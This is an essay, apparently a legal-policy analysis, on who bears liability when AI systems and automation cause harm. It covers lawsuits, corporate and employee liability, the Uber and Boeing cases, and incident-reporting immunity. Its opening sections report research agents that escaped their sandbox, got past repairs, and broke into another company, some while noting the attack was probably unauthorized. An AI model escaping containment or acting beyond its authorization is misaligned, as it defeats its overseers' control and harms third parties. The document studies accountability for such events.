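OpenAI's own timeline supports Nguyen and colleagues on the main point. Agents reached the internet in May, took over the software store in June and did both again in July, which makes the "rare confluence" explanation hard to accept. But Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI tried to control the agents with repairs on July 5 and 6, and the agents got past those repairs within about two days. OpenAI could, however, have kept the tests switched off.

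California's explanation is the most damning. In his November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and told the public its tests were under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

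OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since. He also said OpenAI had dealt constructively with the office of Attorney General Bonta, who alleges that the company stonewalled him.

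The claim about culture will be the hardest to prove. OpenAI's internal records could weaken it, as NASA's written procedures weakened the charge of misconduct in Vaughan's study. Evidence that a manager restarted the tests to meet a release date would support Bonta's account, but evidence that the manager sincerely believed the repairs had worked would not. OpenAI has not published the messages or schedules that would show why the manager restarted the tests, though Bonta can now ask a court to order OpenAI to hand them over.

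### The argument over "rogue"

Many people called the agents "rogue", and the word has become part of the dispute. California's Attorney General dismisses talk of rogue systems as science fiction and says the attack was entirely foreseeable. Nguyen and colleagues object to "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" because they think these words hide the company's decisions. The worry has some basis in law, because an employer usually does not have to pay for harm an employee causes while pursuing his own ends, and calling an agent "rogue" could lead a jury to think of it in the same way.

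Calling the agents "rogue" should not help OpenAI much in California. Under a state law in force since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the attack, and a jury might find that easier to believe if it thinks of the agents as rogue.

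There is also a case for using the word. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, treats the agents' autonomy as the important news. This was the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack by themselves, and the column argues that few people seem ready to face what that implies. The agents did behave in ways nobody had planned. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and took no part, while others wrote that it was probably unauthorized and carried on.

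None of this excuses OpenAI, because a company that knows its agents may ignore their limits has more reason to watch them. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* uses "rogue" in this way when it summarizes a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of failing to rein in agents it knew were out of control.

### What Hugging Face would have to prove

Hugging Face has not sued. If it sued the on-call engineer who gave the advice on June 27 for negligence, it would first have to show that the engineer owed it a duty of care. That is uncertain, because a court might treat its losses as purely financial. Hugging Face could reply that an intruder in its servers had interfered with its property. A negligence claim against OpenAI would face the same difficulty.

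Hugging Face would next have to show that a reasonable engineer with the same information would have recommended stopping the run. The finding that agents were reaching other parts of the network helps its case. But the engineer could answer that the test was supposed to produce hacking, that nobody had mentioned the observation in May, and that the final decision belonged to someone else. The last point is plausible because OpenAI's later reforms included clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting one.

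The claim would probably fail on causation. If the engineer had stopped the run in June, OpenAI might well have restarted it within days, as it did in July after finding something worse. The July agents also got out through a different flaw. The argument that OpenAI would have restarted the run anyway may be enough to defeat the claim in court, though Thompson would not accept it as a moral excuse.

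Whoever approved the restart on July 7 would be easier to sue, because the break-in would almost certainly not have happened that week if the tests had stayed off. This person presumably also knew about the administrator-level compromise. But several people may have made the decision, and Hugging Face would need OpenAI's internal records to identify them.

Hugging Face could bring a negligence claim against OpenAI itself without naming a particular employee. It could still rely on vicarious liability and try to prove that some employee was careless. It could also argue that the company organized its work carelessly, even if each employee behaved reasonably. Nobody who could have kept the tests off seems to have had all the facts from May, June and July, and a company can be negligent for failing to bring such facts together. The restart looks like the strongest part of this claim. OpenAI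 had a monitor it could have switched on, and a few more days offline would have done little harm compared with a break-in at another company.

OpenAI would have a serious defence, because it had tested the sandbox, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws, and it had repaired the one flaw it did know about within two days. Hugging Face would reply that OpenAI needed to foresee only that agents which had already reached the internet might do so again, not the exact flaw they would use. Pusateri's point that every major lab faces the problem would not help OpenAI much, because common practice was no defence in *The T.J. Hooper*. It might even hurt OpenAI's case, since a danger that every lab has identified is foreseeable.

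However, Hugging Face could not make much use of OpenAI's reforms. Under California's rules of evidence, a claimant cannot use safety improvements made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent before it. This rule is meant to keep companies from being afraid to make improvements. The earlier warnings would still be admissible.

Under strict liability, most of the timeline would not matter. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI ran the tests and that the tests led to the break-in, and OpenAI has publicly confirmed both. The two sides would still argue about how much OpenAI owed, and perhaps about whether Hugging Face was partly responsible, since the agents also exploited flaws in its systems and used login credentials that its users had left exposed online.

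No American court has yet held an AI developer strictly liable for an incident like this. Product liability fits badly, because OpenAI never sold or intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. Hugging Face would have to persuade a judge that running hacking agents without their safeguards is, like blasting, so dangerous that whoever does it must pay for the harm. The argument isn't absurd, but OpenAI would answer that developers run these tests to find out which safeguards a model needs, and might run fewer if they became more expensive.

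### The two lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September 2026, and California sued in November. Neither suit is an ordinary negligence or strict liability claim. Details of the nonprofit's case come from Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) and Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

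| | LASST v. OpenAI | California v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Filed** | September 29, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
| **Defendants** | OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation | The same two, plus up to 100 defendants not yet named |
| **Legal basis** | Unfair competition, relying partly on the state's computer crime law | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| **What the claimant wants** | Orders against unauthorized access and unfair practices; legal fees | Orders to change practices; $2,500 per violation from each defendant; restitution; any profits from the violations |
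| **OpenAI's reply** | The suit is "completely without merit" | The suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem all major labs face |

Both cases are before the San Francisco Superior Court, and by early December 2026 there were no reports of a ruling in either. Neither complaint names an engineer or manager, though California's includes unnamed defendants, so people could be added later. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the break-in. In September it asked the court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

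The computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission, so LASST has to address who knew what. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins doubts that OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Lotz reports that LASST alleges that the agents themselves acted knowingly, and that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness".

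The allegation about the agents is hard to reconcile with the argument of Nguyen and colleagues that a model's output does not reflect any knowledge of its own. If a court agreed with them, LASST would need to show that people had the knowledge. Some employees knew in May that an agent had reached the internet, but nothing on the public record shows that anyone knew about the Hugging Face break-in before July 20. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees of a bank knew, but other courts have been reluctant to establish a guilty state of mind that way.

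LASST must also show that OpenAI injured it, which is not obvious because LASST itself was not hacked. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident instead of doing their other work.

California does not have that problem, but its fixed penalties may be small. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, they would together owe $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it runs tests or to give up profits would probably matter more. By late August, before either suit, OpenAI had already paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold, at what it calls significant cost. Outsiders cannot tell whether fear of lawsuits played any part in that.

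Neither suit seeks compensation for Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI in July for details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told a reporter that his group sued because the obvious claimant was doing nothing, which he attributed to "structural reasons". Even if Hugging Face could easily prove its case, OpenAI will not have to compensate it under any of the three rules unless it sues or the two companies settle.

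## Does holding individuals liable make a company safer?

An injured person rarely sues an engineer, because the engineer's employer has more money. Prosecutors and shareholders sometimes have other reasons to pursue a person inside a company, and American law gives them several ways to do it.

### Four legal routes

An employee who carelessly injures someone while doing her job commits a tort herself. Vicarious liability makes her employer liable too, without releasing her. In principle, the patient in the pharmacy case could therefore sue the manager who cut the testing time. The patient would face the same difficulties of proof as before, and the manager would probably have less money than the company to pay damages.

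Criminal negligence is harder to prove because the prosecutor usually has to show, beyond reasonable doubt, a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. Nobody in the pharmacy case came close to such a departure.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine requires much less. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a small company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. The jury had convicted him but failed to agree about the company. *United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to a much larger business. John Park, president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, had left sanitation to subordinates, and inspectors had found rats in the chain's Baltimore warehouse. The Court held that he was still liable if he had the authority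 to prevent or correct the problem and failed to use it, though an officer who was powerless to do so would have a defence. He was fined $250. The doctrine applies only to certain statutes, mostly on food, drugs and pollution, and Congress has not passed a similar one for AI models.

Directors also owe their company a duty of oversight, named after a Delaware court's 1996 *Caremark* decision. They breach it if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, or if they set one up and consciously ignore its warnings. Ordinary carelessness is not enough for a breach. Shareholders bring the claim on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company rather than the people it injured. Mondaq (2021) reports that a Delaware judge described such claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" to win on.

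### What an employee has to lose

A company that pays for every accident already wants its staff to be careful. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argued that the state still has reason to punish the staff as well, because a company can threaten its employees with only limited penalties.

In the paper's example, an employee has a 4% chance of causing a $500,000 accident if he is careless and a 1% chance if he is careful. Being careful takes effort he values at $2,000 and prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. But the most the company can do after an accident is withhold his pay of about $32,000. Carelessness raises his chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, an average loss of about $970. This is less than the $2,000 of effort he saves, so he chooses to be careless.

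Suppose the state also fines him $100,000 after an accident. Carelessness then costs him about $4,000 on average, and he takes care. The company must pay him more to accept the risk of a fine, but its total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000. The cost falls to $37,000 if a court deducts the fine from the company's damages, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend. Otherwise the company pays for part of the harm twice, once in damages and once in wages. The state can threaten more than the employer can because an employee who doesn't pay a criminal fine may go to jail, so he will borrow from relatives if he has to.

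The same reasoning works when care is a matter of degree. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an accident when the employee spends *x* on care, *L* what he personally loses if it happens, and *h* the harm. He spends more until the last dollar saves him only a dollar of expected loss:

−*p*′(*x*) · *L* = 1

It would be best for society if he continued until −*p*′(*x*) · *h* = 1. If *L* is smaller than *h*, he stops too soon. In another of Polinsky and Shavell's calculations, an employee who could cause $1 million of harm takes the right amount of care only if the company can take $939,000 of his assets, on top of his wages. Few engineers have that much, and an AI system could cause far more than $1 million of harm.

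Polinsky and Shavell would therefore punish employees only for carelessness, while keeping the company strictly liable. A careful employee would then face no penalty, so a smaller penalty is enough to induce care. In their first example, an employee must stand to lose about $67,000 if he is penalized for every accident, but only $50,000 if he is penalized only for accidents in which he was careless.

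Whether individual liability makes a company safer depends on a court being able to tell who was careful, which is hard when many people contributed to the harm (the "many-hands problem"). Polinsky and Shavell note that a team member may expect to escape blame because nobody can establish who did what. If investigators would single her out only one time in ten, the penalty would have to be ten times as large to deter her as much, and she would be even less able to afford it.

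A court may also blame someone who did nothing wrong. Polinsky and Shavell warn that employees who fear this mistake may take wasteful precautions or avoid useful work. They are strongly tempted to do so because an accident could ruin an engineer, who gets almost none of the benefit when the product helps someone. If the pharmacy's software team were personally liable for bad answers, the safe choice for them would be to block every question about medicines.

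### Fine the worker, the company or both?

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, only the employee affects the risk, but in practice managers affect it too. *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) models a company whose environmental manager decides how carefully to handle waste, while her superiors decide how much to produce or how much to spend on safety. In this model, the best penalty depends on pay.

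| Can the company adjust her pay to how careful she is? | Does her pay rise when the company's decisions are riskier? | Who should face the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either one, but not both for the full damage |
| No | Yes | The worker |
| Yes | No | The company |
| No | No | Both |

The second row is surprising because a fine on the worker alone also makes the company careful. A worker who has to pay for a spill will demand more money from a company that skimps on safety. This is hard to imagine at an AI developer. The engineer who wrote the data filter could not have asked for extra pay to cover the risk that a manager would later shorten the medical tests. The company could not easily have cut her pay for the missing tables either, because she might have left by the time a patient was hurt.

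That points to the bottom row, where both the individual and the company should pay. This result counts against the view that company liability is always enough. But the model assumes that a fine can match the damage and that everyone can afford it, and Segerson and Tietenberg acknowledge that individuals usually have fewer assets than their employers.

When fines fail because people can't pay them, they consider prison. Jailing people after every accident is costly and generally gives them too little reason to take care, unless it also does great damage to their reputations. Jailing only careless people can work, and if the threat succeeds, nobody goes to prison. The sentence needed depends on how much effort carelessness saves and how likely punishment is, not on how much harm the accident causes. In theory, even a short sentence could deter an engineer from skipping an easy check that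 prevents a catastrophe, if she expected a court to find out.

### Who really pays?

Employers often cover what their employees owe, and when a company pays an engineer's damages, suing her is an indirect way of suing the company. California, where several of the leading AI developers have their headquarters, requires employers to reimburse losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs. Delaware lets companies cover directors and officers who acted in good faith, and most large companies also buy insurance for them. Polinsky and Shavell don't object to such arrangements, as long as the employee and the company together pay exactly the amount of the harm.

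Company fines can also fall on the wrong people. Shareholders bear them, including those who bought their shares after the misconduct, while the managers responsible may have already left with their bonuses. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job and left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. In 2022 he paid a $1 million penalty to settle charges that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety.

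Polinsky and Shavell argue that once a company pays for all the harm it does, fining it more achieves nothing, because it is already doing what it can to control its staff. This is convincing when the careless person is a junior employee, but less so when it is the chief executive, because the people below him can't discipline him and the board may not want to. Prison is most useful against people like him, because it is the one penalty that neither an employer nor an insurer can take on for them.

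### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018 a Volvo test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during tests and relied on the driver instead. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the crash.

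Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Sheila Polk, the prosecutor who reviewed the case, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but she did not explain why in her one-page letter to prosecutors in the next county (Polk, 2019). Those prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The prosecution said that a television show was streaming on her phone and that she'd had "one job". Her lawyers said that she was reading work messages on another phone, and that a crash was bound to happen eventually once Uber had taken the second employee out of the car.

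The safety board named her distraction as the probable cause and thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But it also blamed an "inadequate safety culture" at the company. Uber's self-driving division employed 254 test drivers in Tempe, yet it had no safety department and no manager who worked only on safety. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, partly so it could run more cars.

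Uber had a camera in each car to record the driver, but managers seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones, and fired nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier.

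Drivers already knew they could be fired for using a phone, but they had little chance of being caught, and the prospect of prison after a fatal crash does little to change the behaviour of someone who doesn't expect to crash. The NTSB also described long lapses of attention as a typical effect of supervising automation. Regular checks of the recordings, or a second person in the car, would probably have done more than a harsher penalty, and only Uber could arrange them. When Uber resumed testing, it left the Volvo's emergency braking on and cut the top test speed from 45 mph to 25.

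### One pilot at Boeing

The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge that it had conspired to deceive the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021).

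Prosecutors tried only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, who had advised the FAA on how much training pilots would need. In March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit him. According to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*, the jury apparently accepted that Boeing's engineers had never told him they had made MCAS more powerful. Flying reported that one juror thought the real problem was a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". To convict Forkner of fraud, the jury had to find that he meant to deceive, but when a company's knowledge is divided among many people, an employee can pass on false information that he believes is true.

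Blaming individuals also helped Boeing. Because prosecutors traced the concealment to specific employees, they decided that the misconduct was not pervasive and did not require an independent monitor, according to PubKGroup. The U.S. Department of Justice later wrote that Boeing's controls against fraud had been inadequate at the time. That sounds like a problem with the company, which a monitor might have helped fix.

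Boeing's shareholders sued its directors and officers, alleging that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings before the second. In September 2021 a Delaware judge allowed most of the case against the directors to proceed (The D&O Diary, 2021) but dismissed the claims against the officers (Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also promised to appoint a director with relevant safety or aviation expertise, which may have done more for passenger safety than the payment did.

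### Crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone is the part that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the nearest human protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it, and the plane hit the water less than five minutes later. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them. Under the certification rules, an autopilot was working properly as long as it gave the pilot enough time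 to take over, so, as Elish points out, the pilot was the only part of the system that could officially fail.

She doesn't think this always happens. In the 1980s a radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and most of the blame went to its software and its maker. The technicians couldn't have known that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had already spent months looking for the cause when newspapers took up the story.

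The Uber crash is the closest match among the cases here, and Elish discusses it herself, though she wrote before the safety board's final report and the guilty plea. The match is imperfect because Vasquez was not powerless and could have braked. Prosecutors blamed one of the people responsible and left out the others. Forkner is a worse match, since he was not operating anything and the jury acquitted him. In AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, a former FAA engineer said he was a scapegoat, "a small tooth on a small cog", but also "certainly not innocent".

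In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions, which it said broke company policy and bypassed the usual review. It did not name the person responsible. If the statement is accurate, this person had too much control over the system and deserves some blame. But a company that lets one person rewrite a public chatbot's instructions also has an existing flaw in its own safeguards. xAI had been warned in February, when one of its executives blamed a new employee for another unapproved change, which told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI did not announce measures to stop staff from changing the instructions without review until after the May incident.

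Amazon blamed an engineer for the Kiro outage, which fits Elish's idea better. OpenAI attributed much of the Hugging Face break-in to the agents, which nobody can sue.

Elish is writing about public blance, not legal liability, so courts would need to apply the idea carefully. An employee near the machine may have been careless, and a judge who ignored that would weaken employees' incentive to take care. The greater danger is that prosecutors or managers will stop looking for other causes once they have found that employee.

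### Would it be better to aim at the top?

Many of these objections weaken when the defendant is a senior executive. She sets the budget and the deadlines, so she can restore the two weeks of testing or put a second person in the car. She also usually has more wealth to lose. In 1993 Polinsky and Shavell thought that even the heads of most companies were unlikely to be worth several million dollars, but some founders of AI companies are now billionaires. A founder who owns a tenth of the company already bears roughly a tenth of whatever it has to pay, through the value of her shares. A hired executive with a large bonus and little stock may need a personal penalty more.

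Proving fault gets harder, though, because warnings often fail to reach senior people, as happened at NASA and OpenAI. If the law punishes executives only for what they know, they have a reason not to ask. The *Caremark* duty partly addresses this, because a board can breach it by having no way to learn about a central risk. But directors who set up a mediocre reporting system and read its reports will usually avoid liability.

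The *Park* doctrine deals with it more directly, because executives can be held liable for violations they had the authority to prevent, even if they didn't know about them. They can also go to prison. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg company executives, Jack and Peter DeCoster, to three months each after a salmonella outbreak made thousands of people ill, and an appeals court upheld the sentences. Prosecutors did not have to prove that either man knew the eggs were contaminated. Many people will find that unjust. If executives faced the same risk for every harmful output of an AI model, they might also withhold products that would do far more good than harm.

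A narrower rule would avoid much of this. Legislators could make a named executive personally responsible for a few specific safeguards, such as keeping a monitor running during dangerous tests or giving someone the power to stop them. She would know in advance how to avoid liability, and a court would not have to determine which of many decisions caused the harm. The company would still have to pay for the harm. In *Corporate Accountability for AI*, Petrin mostly wants to hold the organization responsible, but he expects that courts may eventually judge directors solely by the systems and safeguards they put in place. He adds that successful lawsuits over AI harms can serve as warnings that directors must not ignore.

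A list of required safeguards would help only if it included the right ones. A legislature writing such a list for Uber in 2017 might have required a driver in every car, which Uber already had. An executive could also formally comply while discouraging her staff from writing down anything that might later count as a warning to her.

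## Does the threat of blame stop people reporting problems?

A company can fix only the hazards it hears about, and the first person to notice one is often the employee who made a mistake. If she expects to lose her job or face a lawsuit, she may keep it to herself. Individual liability could therefore make the company less safe even if it makes each employee more careful.

Hudson's *Drawing the Line* gives three reasons why people in aviation may not report an incident: they may worry about looking unprofessional, have news that people in authority don't want to hear, or fear prosecution for negligence that they have admitted themselves. According to FlightGlobal, an official at Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organization, believed that for every incident a controller reports, probably more than ten go unreported. That figure is a guess, since nobody can count unreported incidents.

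### Better-led nurses, more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better leaders to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units from two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days, counting only errors that had harmed a patient or could have. Edmondson also surveyed the staff about their managers and colleagues, and 159 of 289 people replied.

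The units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more errors. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Edmondson's preferred explanation was that staff with good managers hide fewer mistakes, not that good managers cause more of them. The way the investigators found each error supports this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that also showed up in the charts, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. A second researcher, who had not seen the error counts, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit. In one of the stricter units, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), a nurse who had made a mistake said she was "made to feel like a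 two-year-old who had been bad."

Edmondson's findings are good evidence that counts of reported errors can mislead, but weaker evidence about the effect of blame. When she asked staff directly whether their unit held mistakes against them, the answers had a correlation of only 0.44 with the error rates, which was not statistically significant. She also could not tell whether the open units were safer, because nobody knew how many errors had happened. She did not study liability either. Units in the same hospital work under the same malpractice law, so a difference in openness between them must come from something else, such as the nurse manager.

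### Immunity for pilots

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air-traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline had warned only its own pilots.

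The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme the following spring, but most aviation organizations opposed it because they did not trust an agency that could also punish their members. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the programme under the name Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names from each report before anyone else sees it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

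According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), the number of reports increased about tenfold. The change in who received them probably accounts for much of the increase, because the FAA seems to have offered to waive penalties under its own programme too. Eisenbraun also describes a better test of immunity, an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near misses that ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year, and reports then fell so far that it abandoned the scheme. However, this account comes from aviation groups that were lobbying Congress to keep immunity at the time.

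The current protection is narrow. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still record that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

- she broke the rule inadvertently;
- the case involves no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unfit to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she sent NASA a report within ten days.

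People have kept reporting under these terms. According to its *ASRS Program Briefing*, NASA received about 400 reports a month in the programme's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Some of that growth has little to do with immunity, since people can now file online and NASA accepts electronic reports from other safety programmes.

None of these numbers measures safety. NASA received 39% fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019 because the pandemic had grounded much of the traffic. *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987) describes how, after the government fired most of its air-traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA cited falling numbers of near-miss reports as a sign that flying was still safe. A consumer group then discovered that many reports had never reached the database. The FAA raised its 1984 figure from 299 to 589, which showed that near-miss reports had been rising. Yet in 1985, when the FAA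 counted 777 near misses, there were only 24 mid-air collisions, the second-lowest total in twenty years.

Individual reports can still remove a hazard. One night a pilot approaching Las Vegas was cleared to descend to 3,500 feet. He had to ask at least three times before a controller told him the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, so it alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. Nobody can say whether the change prevented a crash, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

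### The Danish law

Advocates of protection most often cite Denmark. In August 2001 a new law gave pilots, controllers and others immunity for most incidents they reported within 72 hours. Danish controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the international aviation safety network GAIN.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks because part of the increase came from kinds of incident that controllers had not reported before. GAIN also counts losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Controllers reported 15 of these in the earlier year, apparently all of that year's reports. They reported between 40 and 50 in the first year under the new law, so reports of this kind of incident roughly tripled, and the new kinds made up the rest of the increase. Pilots already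 had a voluntary system, and their reports rose by more than 75%.

The law that granted immunity also made it illegal not to report, and illegal for officials to disclose a report, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Any of these three changes could have produced the increase.

An earlier episode suggests that confidentiality matters a good deal. In 1997 the Danish regulator had to release incident reports under the freedom of information act, and in 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996. Christensen, who worked for the regulator, describes this in *Learning from Incidents* (2007) and mentions no change in penalties.

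Christensen also comes closest to showing that reports made flying safer. The reports had revealed a problem with runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be, and the regulator began a campaign against them in autumn 2002. Recorded incursions by private pilots rose from 23 that year to 52 the next, perhaps because the campaign made people more likely to report them, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 over the three years to 2006. Part of the fall is probably real, since Danish reporting as a whole did not collapse. But most of the problem was at one airport with a complicated layout, and there is no similar airport to compare it with.

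### A line between error and recklessness

Few safety researchers want to protect everyone who reports. Reason, who distinguished active failures from latent conditions, objected to "no-blame" policies because they did not deal with people who knowingly and repeatedly took dangerous risks. He and others proposed a "just culture" instead, in which staff know in advance what their employer will punish. A common version, based on the work of the engineer and lawyer David Marx, has three categories of behavior. All the examples except the last come from the pharmacy case, because nobody there was reckless.

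| Behaviour | What the employer should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest error:** she did something she didn't mean to do | Support her and fix whatever made the error likely | The engineer didn't notice that his filter removed the drug tables |
| **Risky behaviour:** she took a shortcut without seeing the danger, or thought it justified | Coach her and remove the reason for the shortcut | The software team switched off a medical filter that blocked too many harmless questions |
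| **Recklessness:** she knew of a serious, unjustified risk and took it anyway | Punish her | A manager watches the assistant recommend a dangerous combination of drugs and launches it unchanged |

To tell these apart, Reason suggested asking whether an equally competent and well-motivated colleague would have done the same in that situation (the substitution test). If so, punishing the employee achieves little. In his foreword to the GAIN guide, Reason wrote that aviation organizations using such methods judged that only about 10% of the actions that contributed to bad events were culpable.

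The test would also excuse a bad habit that everyone shares, such as NASA's growing tolerance of damaged O-rings. That is acceptable when an employer is deciding whom to discipline, because management is responsible for shared habits. It would be a poor rule for deciding whether the company should pay, and the court in *The T.J. Hooper* rejected a similar rule. The developer can keep the two decisions separate by compensating the patient for its engineer's carelessness without disciplining the engineer.

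Dekker thinks who gets to draw the line matters more than where it is. People judge an act "reckless" afterwards, usually knowing how it turned out. The case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, shows how far such judgements can differ. In December 2017 she gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught admitted the mistake at once. Her hospital fired her, but in 2018 Tennessee's health department decided to take no action against her licence. Prosecutors charged her the next year, and the state's nursing board later revoked her licence. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and a judge gave her three years' probation.

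A nurse deciding whether to report an error can't rely on her hospital's policy if a prosecutor may take a different view. New Zealand's aviation regulator had a similar problem when it decided to treat only recklessness as grounds for using a report in law enforcement, because the statute still made carelessness an offence. The regulator believed this was why many people in aviation still thought twice before reporting. In a company, the person who decides whether someone was reckless often has an interest in the answer. For example, the manager judging a tester may be the one who cut her testing time.

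### Can a report become an alibi?

Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in the late 1970s, complained that pilots who regularly broke the rules were escaping punishment by filing reports. He had a point, because under the original scheme one report protected everyone involved in an incident, and FAA inspectors dropped their investigations when they learned that a report existed. Bond wanted to abolish the immunity, but after protests from pilots and Congress he settled in 1979 for a narrower version that protects only the person who reports.

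The narrower version addresses most of his complaint. It leaves the violation on the pilot's record, so she can't use the protection again for five years. It does not cover deliberate violations, and the FAA can still act on evidence it gets from other sources. An injured passenger can still sue the airline, because the FAA waives only its own penalties.

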